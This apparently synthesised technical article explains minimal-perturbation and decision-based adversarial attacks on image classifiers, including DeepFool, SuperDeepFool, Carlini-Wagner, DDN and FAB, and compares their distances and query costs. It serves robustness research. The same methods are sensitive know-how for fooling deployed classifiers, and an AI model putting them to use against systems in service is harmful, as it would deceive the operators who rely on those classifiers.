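# Minimal-perturbation and decision-based attacks on classifiers: DeepFool, HopSkipJump and query efficiency

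## The nearest input that a classifier labels differently

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier, for instance, takes a photograph and returns a label such as "bagel" or "whale". A minimal-perturbation attack searches for the smallest change to the photograph that makes the classifier return a different label. For ordinary neural networks, that change is often too slight for a person to see. Some methods, such as DeepFool, guide the search with calculations on the network's inner workings. Others, known as decision-based attacks, use only the labels the classifier returns, so the attacker has to try one altered image after another. HopSkipJump is one of these. Researchers use both kinds to measure how much disturbance a classifier can withstand. Decision-based attacks also give an idea of how hard it would be for an outsider to fool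 a system already in use.

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. Image files store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and most papers divide by 255 to scale the values to between 0 and 1. The classifier computes a score for every label from these numbers and returns the label with the highest score. Each possible image is a point in a d-dimensional space, which the classifier divides into regions, one per label. The decision boundary is the set of points where these regions meet and two labels tie for the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that is so close to a correctly labelled one that people see no difference, but that lies on the wrong side of the boundary. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows two pictures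 of a bagel that look the same, but a neural network labels the second as a piano.

Most of the experiments use one of three public collections of labelled images. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 colour images in each of ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so d = 3,072. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of colour photographs, which experimenters commonly rescale to 224 by 224 pixels, giving d = 150,528.

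### Measuring the size of a change

Write x for the original image and r for the change, so that the altered image is x + r. "Smallest" then depends on how one measures r, and the literature mainly uses three measures, all of which go by the name of norms:

- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of r: square the change to each of the d numbers, add up the squares and take the root.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number.
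- The ℓ0 norm is the count of pixels that change at all, by however much.

An ℓ2 distance is easier to interpret when converted into grey levels. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, report a median ℓ2 distance of 0.559 for their method on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries per image. Dividing 0.56 by the square root of 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, gives a root-mean-square change of 0.0101 per value, or about 2.6 grey levels out of 255. Few people would notice this change. In an ImageNet picture, the same distance is spread over 49 times as many values and comes to less than 0.4 of a grey level, so ℓ2 distances on the two datasets are not directly comparable. If the whole 0.56 went into one colour value of one CIFAR-10 pixel, that value would change by 143 levels and leave a visible speck.

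A cap on the ℓ2 norm limits the total change but not how it is spread across the image. A cap on the ℓ∞ norm keeps the change to each number small but still allows a large total. For example, a CIFAR-10 image in which every number moves by 8 grey levels, a common cap, is at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from the original. A cap on the ℓ0 norm allows large changes to a few pixels. A model that is robust under one norm may not be robust under another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model which withstands changes spread across the whole image may be much weaker against changes to a few pixels.

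### The minimum-norm problem and the fixed-budget problem

With a norm chosen, and with k(x) for the label of x, the problem is this:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x), with every number in x + r still between 0 and 1.

The solution is the minimal perturbation at x, and its size is the boundary distance at x. (Strictly, the closest point lies on the boundary, and changing the label takes an arbitrarily small further step.) For a neural network there is no formula for the solution, so an attack searches for it, and the size of any label-changing perturbation it finds is an upper bound on the boundary distance. If an attack finds an altered image with a different label at distance 0.56, the boundary is at most 0.56 away, but there may be another such image at 0.3 in a direction the attack didn't search.

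Much of the literature prefers a second formulation, which fixes a budget ε in advance and tests whether any change of size at most ε alters the label. The usual approach is to maximise the classifier's loss, which is large when the classifier is badly wrong, over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, calls the two families MinNorm and FixedBudget. A fixed-budget attack is not designed to make r smaller once it is within ε. It returns a success or a failure, and a success shows only that the distance to the boundary is at most ε.

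Results from minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks can be shown on one curve, which plots the share of images whose distance is at most ε against ε. If a minimum-norm attack on five images finds distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, the curve is at 60% when ε = 0.5. A fixed-budget attack of equal strength would have the same success rate at that budget. The median distance, which minimum-norm papers tend to quote, is the ε at which the curve reaches one half, here also 0.5. The distances therefore give the success rate at every budget, whereas the 60% figure alone doesn't show whether the other two images need a perturbation of 0.51 or 5. Running a fixed-budget attack repeatedly at different values of ε also traces the curve.

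Many papers plot the same curve upside down, as the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly at each ε, which they call robust accuracy. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy. The curves of two classifiers can cross, so which one looks more robust can depend on the choice of ε. Scionis and colleagues found such changes when they took published defences that a standard benchmark ranks at one reference ε and ranked them again at other values. On CIFAR-10, under the ℓ2 norm, 17 defences moved by at least five places, and on ImageNet, under ℓ∞, all ten models moved by at least two. Testing at a single ε is fair when there is a reason for choosing that value, but Scionis and colleagues regard the benchmark values as arbitrary, and the changes in rank suggest that the choice matters a good deal.

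The curve is only as accurate as the distances used to compute it. If the attack misses nearer points, the measured success rate is too low at some budgets and the classifier appears more robust than it is. High robust accuracy may therefore result from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

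The problem stated above is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label t beforehand, and the condition becomes k(x + r) = t. If the target is "piano", getting a picture of a bagel classified as "whale" is a failure. The untargeted boundary distance is the smallest of the targeted distances over all wrong labels, so the smallest perturbation for a targeted attack is always at least as large as for an untargeted one. With 1,000 classes, a randomly chosen target may be far away.

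How the attacker searches depends on which of three levels of access they have to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how fast a score changes as each of the d numbers in the image changes. A score-based attacker has no weights but receives the scores. If a small alteration lowers the score for "bagel" from 0.91 to 0.90, it was a step in a useful direction. A decision-based attacker receives only the top label. That label stays "bagel" until an alteration crosses the boundary, however near it comes, so a single failed try gives no hint of which way to go. Many papers, including the one by Li and colleagues, call score-based attacks soft-label and decision-based attacks hard-label.

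Anyone who studies their own model can give themselves white-box access. According to NIST (2025), the American standards institute, the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. An attacker with decision-based access is in the position of a customer of an online image classifier, who submits a picture and may get back only a label, such as "bagel". Each input sent and label returned counts as one query. *GuidedRay* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which the attacker has an image, a target label, a maximum permitted change ε, a maximum number of queries Q, and at least one genuine image of the target class to start from.

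Queries cost money, take time and leave traces. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, their limit of 25,000 queries would take 14 minutes for one image, and an operator might well treat a long run of nearly identical pictures as fraud. Published estimates of how many queries an attack needs vary widely. NIST says recent techniques typically need under 1,000, while *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives up to tens of thousands. Neither figure means much without the size of the resulting perturbation.

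It is less clear that criminals search for minimal perturbations. NIST cites a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of an optimisation method. For now, the use of minimal perturbations for measurement is better documented.

### From a slow search to a single step

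Researchers had shown by 2004 that small edits could get spam past linear filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the minimum-norm problem for deep networks and gave adversarial examples their name. They looked for the smallest ℓ2 change r that would make the network assign an image x a chosen label t. Labels change in jumps, so there is no gradient for an optimiser to follow. They therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty and minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t) using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. The constant c sets the weight on distance relative to the loss. They searched for the value of c that gave the closest successful image, running a new optimisation for each value. The method would be exact for a convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex, so here too the result is only an upper bound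 on the smallest distance. On one small MNIST network, the decision boundary was close to the training images, but random changes rarely reached it. Optimised changes with an average root-mean-square size of 0.065, about 17 grey levels, reduced accuracy on those images from 100% to zero, whereas random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3% of them.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with one step, the fast gradient sign method:

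r = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the loss for the correct label and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the image. The step moves every number in the image by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change with an ℓ∞ norm of ε could raise it more. Their explanation of why such a small change suffices also assumes linearity. Take a weighted sum of d pixel values in which the weights have average magnitude m. The step shifts the sum by εmd, which grows with d while the ℓ∞ norm stays at ε, so in a large image many invisible changes add up to a big one. With ε = 0.007, a single step changed the label that GoogLeNet gave to an ImageNet photograph. On MNIST they used ε = 0.25, and one of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the resulting images. But 0.25 is 64 grey levels on every pixel, nearly four times the average change that Szegedy and colleagues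 had needed, though on a different network.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, later timed both methods on the same CIFAR-10 network. The 2013 search took more than 50 seconds per image and found changes whose ℓ2 norm averaged 2.4% of the image's own. The single step took 0.18 seconds, and its changes averaged 12%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the single-step method, which aims for a small ℓ∞ norm. They also ran it with one ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so images near the boundary were changed more than necessary. Even so, a fivefold gap is too large for a method meant to measure distance to the boundary. DeepFool closes most of the gap with a few gradient steps, and the first label-only attacks later sought the same minimum without gradients.

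## DeepFool: treating the boundary as flat, one step at a time

If a classifier's decision boundary is flat, a short formula gives the nearest point on it, so the minimum-norm problem needs no search. DeepFool applies that formula to neural networks. It calculates where the boundary would lie if it were flat, moves to the nearest point on that flat boundary, and repeats from there until the label changes.

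### When the boundary really is flat

Suppose a classifier has two labels and computes a single number, f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights and w·x is the weighted sum of the pixel values. It returns one label when f is positive and the other when f is negative, so the boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. This is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in general. A change r carries x onto the boundary exactly when w·r = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w·r is at most ‖w‖‖r‖, so every r that reaches the boundary has a length of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖. Only one r is exactly that long, and it runs parallel to w:

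r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

For f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, the starting point (4, 2) gives f = 10. The vector w = (3, 4) has length 5, so the point is 10/5 = 2 away from the boundary, and the step is r = −(10/25)(3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6). It ends at (2.8, 0.4), where f = 8.4 + 1.6 − 10 = 0.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues carry the argument over to other norms by using Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz. The ℓp norm of r raises the size of each entry to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. Hölder's inequality bounds w·r by the ℓp norm of r times the ℓq norm of w, where q = p/(p − 1). The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm, and the boundary distance becomes |f(x)|/‖w‖_q. The change that attains it has the entries

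rᵢ = −f(x) |wᵢ|^(q−1) sign(wᵢ) / ‖w‖_q^q

With p = 2 this is the earlier formula. As p grows towards infinity, q falls to 1, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. At the other end is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, whose dual is the ℓ∞ norm. Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, write out the step for all three norms. For the example they give:

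| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w = (3, 4) | Distance | Change r |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 10/5 = 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (−1.43, −1.43) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 | (0, −2.5) |

The ℓ1 step puts the whole change into the coordinate with the largest weight. The ℓ∞ step moves every coordinate by the same amount, as the fast gradient sign method does, but DeepFool calculates the step size instead of requiring someone to choose ε.

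### Following a curved boundary

In a neural network f is not linear, but close to any point x it is nearly equal to its tangent, f(x) + ∇f(x)·r. DeepFool puts the gradient ∇f(x) where the weights w stood and takes the step that would reach the boundary if the tangent were exact:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

It then computes a new gradient at xᵢ₊₁ and steps again, stopping as soon as the label changes. The perturbation is the total displacement from the starting image.

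DeepFool's steps are easy to follow by hand for the function f = x₂ − x₁², whose boundary is a parabola and whose gradient is (−2x₁, 1). From (1, 0), where f = −1, the first step goes to (0.6, 0.2), the second to (0.521, 0.266) and the third to (0.518, 0.269). The value of f rises to −0.16, then −0.006, then −0.00001. After three steps the point is almost exactly on the boundary, but its label has not changed. More steps won't change it either, because the parabola bends away from this side and every step falls slightly short.

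For this reason DeepFool multiplies the final displacement by 1.02. In the example, this lengthens the displacement from 0.552 to 0.563 and moves the point across the boundary. The nearest boundary point is 0.538 away. According to a comment in *deepfool.py*, a copy of the program on GitHub, the factor guards against "vanishing updates". It also makes every distance that DeepFool reports slightly too large.

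The method also drops the original problem's requirement that every pixel value in the altered image stay between 0 and 1. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) point out that a real image must also use whole grey levels, because image files store only those. Both conditions restrict the permitted changes, so the true minimum without them is never larger than the true minimum with them. Implementations can enforce the first condition by clipping, and CleverHans, a software library of attacks, has settings for the lowest and highest allowed pixel values.

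### Choosing among many labels

Now let the network have C labels, and let k₀ be the label of the original image. For every rival label k, DeepFool computes how far the rival's score lies behind that of k₀, and the gradient of this difference. If the scores were linear, the region labelled k₀ would be a polyhedron, with a face wherever k₀ ties with a rival and no other label scores higher. The hyperplane on which k₀ ties with rival k lies at the distance

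|f_k(x) − f_k₀(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_k₀(x)‖

DeepFool computes this distance for every rival, moves to the nearest hyperplane, and then recomputes everything because the scores are not linear. The nearest rival may not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose k₀ scores 5, two rivals score 3 and 1, and their gradient differences from k₀ have lengths 1 and 4. The distances are then (5 − 3)/1 = 2 and (5 − 1)/4 = 1, so DeepFool steps towards the label with the third-highest score.

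The amount of computation grows with the number of labels. Brau and colleagues estimate that K steps with C labels take 2CK forward and backward passes through the network. K is about 3, so the 1,000 labels of ImageNet require 6,000 passes per image. To reduce this, CleverHans computes gradients only for the highest-scoring labels, and *deepfool.py* uses ten labels by default, which lowers the total to 60 passes by the same formula. There is a small risk that the program will miss the label with the nearest boundary, because that label may have a low score that rises steeply.

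Both programs work with the raw scores rather than the probabilities that softmax, the usual last layer, computes from them. The raw scores suit the method much better. If two labels' scores differ by 4 and the difference falls by 1 for every unit of distance, the boundary is 4 units away and one step on the raw scores reaches it. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.964 at the starting point and hardly changes there, because probabilities level off near 0 and 1. A tangent to the probability difference at that point would therefore put the boundary 27 units away.

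### Newton's method with too many unknowns

Newton's method solves an equation f(x) = 0 in one unknown by following the tangent to zero, which gives the step −f(x)/f′(x). DeepFool for two labels solves the same equation in d unknowns. One equation cannot determine d numbers, so the solutions form a surface (the boundary), and the tangent equation has a hyperplane of solutions. Choosing a step therefore requires a rule, and the natural one is to take the shortest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this makes their two-label algorithm an existing one, the normal flow method. *Simple Approximate Varieties for Sets of Empirical Points* (2010), which is not about classifiers, describes the method for systems of equations and already calls it classical. That version stops when the steps become negligible, whereas DeepFool stops when the label changes.

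The connection explains why DeepFool needs so few steps. Let μ be the smallest length of the gradient in the neighbourhood of the starting point, and let L be the greatest rate at which the gradient changes there. Polyak and Tremba show that if δ = L|f(x₀)|/(2μ²) is below 1, and the neighbourhood is large enough to contain the steps, then after k steps

|f(x_k)| ≤ (2μ²/L) δ^(2^k)

The exponent doubles with every step. If δ = 0.1, the last factor is 0.1 at the start, 0.01 after one step, 0.0001 after two and 0.00000001 after three. The theorem requires a small f, a steep gradient and little curvature. These conditions are more likely to hold when the boundary is close. The theorem also assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, but in many networks it does not.

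But the theorem is about reaching the boundary, while the minimum-norm problem is to find the nearest point on it. Polyak and Tremba say they cannot guarantee that their solution is the one closest to the start, and they list an algorithm for finding the closest one as an open problem. *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations* (2025), which allows for functions with kinks, likewise describes its iterates as approaching a set of solutions, not a particular one. Each step is the shortest from the current point, but after the first step that point is no longer the original image, so the steps can add up to a displacement that is not the shortest.

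Having more than two labels adds another difficulty, because DeepFool chooses the nearest rival afresh at each step and never revisits earlier choices. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the procedure greedy and don't guarantee that it reaches the minimum, saying only that the perturbations it finds are very small and probably good approximations. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) classes the method as a heuristic for the same reason. Brau and colleagues add that DeepFool stops when it enters another region, so it ensures only that the label has changed.

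### Two ways to miss the nearest point

DeepFool can miss the nearest boundary point, as it does when the boundary is the parabola f = x₂ − x₁² = 0. At (0, 1), f = 1 and the gradient is (0, 1), so one step leads straight down to (0, 0), which lies on the boundary at a distance of 1. The nearest boundary points are (0.707, 0.5) and (−0.707, 0.5), both 0.866 away. Further steps would not find them, since f is already zero at (0, 0). Every neighbouring point of the parabola is closer to (0, 1) than (0, 0) is.

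The error arises because the parabola curves up around the starting point. From a start on the same axis at a height of 0.5 or less, (0, 0) would be the closest boundary point and DeepFool would be exactly right. The error therefore depends on how sharply the boundary bends compared with how far away it is. Brau and colleagues prove a precise version of this for a related method, which searches for the boundary along the gradient direction at the original image. If the boundary is regular enough, there is a band around it within which the resulting distance has a bounded error, and the width of the band depends on the first and second derivatives of f.

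The shortest displacement to the boundary must be parallel to the boundary normal at its end point, provided the boundary is smooth there. Otherwise, moving the end point slightly along the boundary would make the displacement shorter. The displacement from (0, 1) to (0, 0) also satisfies this condition, since both it and the normal at (0, 0) are vertical, but it is not the shortest. An attacker who finds a clear angle between the displacement and the normal therefore knows that a shorter perturbation exists, but finding no angle does not prove that the perturbation is minimal.

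The second fault appears when DeepFool starts from (0.5, 1). Here f = 0.75 and the gradient is (−1, 1), so the first step goes to (0.875, 0.625). This point is beyond the boundary, so DeepFool stops there with a displacement of 0.530, before the 2% is added. A minimal perturbation cannot end beyond the boundary, because a shorter change in the same direction would already have reached it. Pulling the end point back along the same line to the boundary reduces the displacement to 0.457. The minimum is 0.442, so DeepFool's result was 20% too long, and the reduced displacement is still about 3% too long. The remaining error is in the direction, since the displacement and the boundary normal at the new end point are 14 degrees apart.

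In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) looked for both faults in networks trained on CIFAR-10. On a ResNet-18, they gradually shrank DeepFool's perturbations and counted how many still changed the label. The count dropped sharply only at about 90% of the original length, whereas it would have dropped at once if the perturbations had ended on the boundary. The factor of 1.02 accounts for only a small part of this excess length. On four other networks, pulling the end points back along the line shortened the distances by 15% to 19%. On an ordinarily trained Wide ResNet, for example, the distance fell from 0.19 to 0.16. This step takes a handful of extra label checks and no new gradients, so there seems to be little reason to leave it out when the aim is to measure distance.

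The directions were further off. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues computed the cosine of the angle between DeepFool's perturbation and the gradient at its end point, which should be 1 for a minimal perturbation. It was 0.89 on LeNet, a small, older network, but 0.21 on the Wide ResNet (an angle of about 78 degrees) and 0.14 on the ResNet-18 (about 82 degrees). Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the perturbations on the larger networks do point slightly towards the normal to the boundary. Overshoot past the boundary can't fully explain the low cosines, because on the ResNet-18 they did not gather near 1 even after the end points had been pulled back. Later gradient-based attacks found closer boundary points on such networks.

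### The experiments of 2015

None of this was known when DeepFool appeared, and it did very well against the two methods then available, the fast gradient sign method and the 2013 search by Szegedy and colleagues. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the three methods on six networks. For each image, they divided the ℓ2 length of the perturbation by the ℓ2 length of the image, then averaged this ratio over the test set. The table gives the average ratio for each method, with the time per image in brackets.

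| Network and data | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | 2013 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (0.05 s) | 0.39 (0.01 s) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (0.22 s) | 0.13 (0.05 s) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (0.51 s) | 0.035 (0.05 s) | not run |
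| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.80 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | not run |

DeepFool typically changed the label in fewer than three iterations. Its perturbations were 4% to 23% shorter than those of the 2013 search, and it found them at least 30 times as fast. On GoogLeNet, its perturbations were about 25 times shorter than those of the fast gradient sign method. The times are from a 2015 laptop, except those for the ImageNet networks, which ran on a graphics card.

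In a picture whose colour values have a root-mean-square level of 120 out of 255, a ratio of 0.0019 amounts to a root-mean-square change of about 0.23 of a grey level. Saving the picture in an ordinary image file would round most of the changes away. The ratio therefore measures how close the boundary is to the image in the network's input space, not the size of a change that someone could make to a stored photograph.

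The averages cover the whole test set, including images the network already misclassified. On ImageNet, CaffeNet was wrong on 42.6% of the images and GoogLeNet on 31.3%. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* remarks that pushing a misclassified image over the nearest boundary may correct its label. This hardly matters for a study of boundaries, but it means the averages don't exactly measure the distance from a right answer to a wrong one.

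Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the comparison in the ℓ∞ norm, which suits the fast gradient sign method better, using the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They measured each perturbation as the largest change in the image divided by the image's largest value. DeepFool's perturbations were still smaller, at 0.008 against 0.024 on Network in Network and 0.10 against 0.26 on the MNIST LeNet. Its advantage had shrunk to a factor of about two to three, and some of that must be due to the fast gradient sign method using a single ε for all images.

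They also trained the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs (passes through the training set) on perturbed images only, at half the earlier learning rate. One copy of each network got images perturbed by DeepFool, and another got images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. They computed the perturbed images once and reused them in every epoch. With the DeepFool images, the average distance to the boundary, as measured by DeepFool, rose by 50% on the MNIST networks and by about 40% on Network in Network. The test error fell slightly on all four networks. With the fast gradient sign images, the networks could end up less robust than before, and their test errors rose sharply, from 11.5% to 21.2% on Network in Network and from 1% to 4.4% on the MNIST LeNet.

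Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the second set of perturbations was too large. They tested this by fine-tuning a network on DeepFool perturbations scaled to two and three times their length, and its robustness fell. Their explanation is that a large enough change can turn one digit into another. They show a handwritten 1 that comes to resemble a 7 as the perturbation grows, and a network trained on this image with the label "1" learns something false. The sizes in the table make this plausible for MNIST, where the fast gradient sign perturbations on LeNet were on average as long as the images themselves. On CIFAR-10 they were only about an eighth as long, so few of them can have turned one object into another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also suggest that heavily altered images look unlike anything in the test set, which is a more convincing explanation for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow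 and colleagues reported the opposite result on MNIST, a drop in test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, but they trained with a modified loss.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned Network in Network on fast gradient sign images again, at a tenth of the earlier learning rate, and measured its robustness after each epoch with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool showed a loss of robustness after the first epoch. The fast gradient sign method missed this loss and exaggerated the later gains, which shows that measuring with a weak attack can get the direction of a change wrong as well as its size.

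The same worry applies to the gains of 40% and 50%, because DeepFool both generated the training images and measured the result. A network may learn to resist the perturbations that one attack tends to find but remain vulnerable to others. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that researchers do not accept such a test as standard, and they checked their networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks not used in the training.

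Researchers now usually train robust models through adversarial training, in which they compute new perturbed images for each batch against the current network. This has replaced brief fine-tuning on a fixed set of DeepFool images. The perturbations usually come from a fixed-budget attack, most often projected gradient descent, which repeats small gradient steps and moves the image back within the budget whenever it leaves. Researchers can also use minimum-norm attacks if they are fast enough. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs and then for 60 more on images from their successor to DeepFool, with the ℓ2 size of the perturbations capped at 2.6.

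## How near the true minimum gradient-based attacks come

An attack can only give an upper bound on the boundary distance, however many directions it searches. A lower bound above zero requires a proof that the classifier assigns the same label to every image within a certain distance. Proofs that give the exact minimum are feasible only for small networks, so for large networks researchers mostly compare one upper bound with another.

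DeepFool gives loose upper bounds on the minimum perturbation because it stops beyond the decision boundary and, on larger networks, its perturbation points far from the boundary normal. Later attacks correct one or both faults, usually by continuing to search after the label first changes.

### Attacks that refine the first success

The attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017 returns to the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues, but with a different penalty. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, write its objective for a target label t as

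minimise ‖r‖ + c · g(x + r), where g(x′) = max(best rival score at x′ − Z_t(x′), 0)

Here Z_t is the raw score of the target, and the best rival score is the highest among all the other labels. The penalty g is the amount by which the target trails, and it is zero once the target leads. From then on the objective is just the distance, so moving deeper into the target region only increases it. Suppose the target trails by 2 and gains 1 for every unit of distance. At distance s the objective is s + c(2 − s) until s reaches 2. The minimum is at s = 0, the original image, if c is below 1, and at s = 2, exactly on the boundary, if c is above 1. The right c differs from image to image, so the attack repeats the optimisation for a series of values, which makes it slow.

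DDN (decoupled direction and norm), which Rony, Hafemann and colleagues published in 2019, does without c. It treats the direction of the displacement r and its length ε separately. With J for the loss on the correct label, each iteration does three things:

1. Turn the displacement: r ← r + α∇J/‖∇J‖.
2. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current image already has a wrong label, and by 1 + γ if it doesn't.
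3. Rescale r to the length ε.

The step size α and the fraction γ are small. With γ = 0.05, fourteen successes in a row halve the length. The length soon fluctuates around the value needed to reach the boundary while the direction keeps improving, and the attack returns the shortest successful displacement. Dividing by ‖∇J‖ keeps the size of the gradient from affecting the step.

Pintor and colleagues extended this approach to the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms in the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN, 2021). When FMN finds an adversarial example, it reduces the maximum perturbation size towards the smallest that has succeeded so far, and its adjustments get smaller as the run proceeds. ALMA, another 2021 attack, keeps a penalty but adjusts its weight during a single run.

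The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein published in 2020, resembles DeepFool in projecting the current point onto the linearised boundary. FAB also projects the original image onto the same hyperplane, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. This pulls the search back towards the original image, and DeepFool has no equivalent step. Each time FAB finds an adversarial example, it moves part of the way back to the original and continues from there.

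The Brendel and Bethge attack (2019) starts from an image that already has a wrong label. It finds a boundary point between that image and the original and then moves along the boundary. At each step it treats the boundary as flat within a small region and calculates which permitted point there lies closest to the original.

The ℓ0 norm is difficult for gradient-based attacks because it counts changed values, and a count has no useful gradient. σ-zero, from 2024, replaces the count with a smooth sum in which a change of size a contributes a²/(a² + σ). With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 and a change of 0.01 contributes only 0.09. The attack also resets very small changes to zero while it runs.

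### Aligning the displacement with the boundary normal

SuperDeepFool adds one step to DeepFool. A minimal perturbation is parallel to the boundary normal at its end point, so once DeepFool has reached a point with displacement r and gradient w, SuperDeepFool keeps only the part of r that lies along w:

r ← (r·w / ‖w‖²) w

The projection can never lengthen the displacement, but it may move the point back into the original region. If it does, DeepFool runs again from there, and the two steps alternate until a projection leaves the point misclassified.

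The parabola f = x₂ − x₁² illustrates the gain from the projection. From (0.5, 1), DeepFool stopped beyond the boundary with a displacement of (0.375, −0.375), of length 0.530. Projecting this displacement onto the gradient at the end point, (−1.75, 1), gives (0.444, −0.254), which has length 0.512 and still crosses the boundary. Pulling the end point back along this new line reduces the length to 0.442, which equals the minimum to three decimals, compared with 0.457 without the projection. From (0, 1), the projection changes nothing because DeepFool's displacement is already parallel to the gradient at its end point, so the result stays 15% too long.

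Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of alternating DeepFool steps with projections on a CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool alone reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.15 with 14 gradients per image. Adding one projection after every DeepFool step reduced the distance to 0.13, and adding one after each complete DeepFool run reduced it to 0.10, with 32 gradients. Three projections after every step reduced it only to 0.14, perhaps because repeated projections undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

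The directions also improved, with the average cosine between the displacement and the gradient at its end point rising from 0.21 to 0.80 on a Wide ResNet and from 0.14 to 0.72 on a ResNet-18. The final cosines correspond to angles of about 37 and 44 degrees, so the displacements are still far from parallel to the gradient, and a shorter perturbation must exist wherever the boundary is smooth.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also compared SuperDeepFool with competing attacks. The table gives median ℓ2 distances, with the average number of gradients per image in brackets.

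| Attack | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
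| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

On the two ordinarily trained networks, DeepFool's distances are about three times SuperDeepFool's. FAB, FMN, ALMA and SuperDeepFool work quite differently, yet their distances on these networks are within 0.02 of one another. This agreement is some evidence that they are near the minimum, but not proof, because all four follow gradients and may miss the same closer points.

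On a robustly trained MNIST network, the attacks' results differed much more. ALMA found a median perturbation of 1.26 with 1,000 gradients, SuperDeepFool 1.37 with 52, FAB 3.34 and DeepFool 5.31. Cutting ALMA's run from 1,000 iterations to 100 made its perturbations four times as large. An attack that comes close to the true minimum on one network can therefore be far from it on another, or on the same network with a shorter run.

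### Exact minima on small networks

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between on and off, such a network is linear, and standard software can find the exact nearest input with a different label in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. The difficulty is that a network with 72 hidden units has up to 2⁷² (about 5 × 10²¹) on-off patterns.

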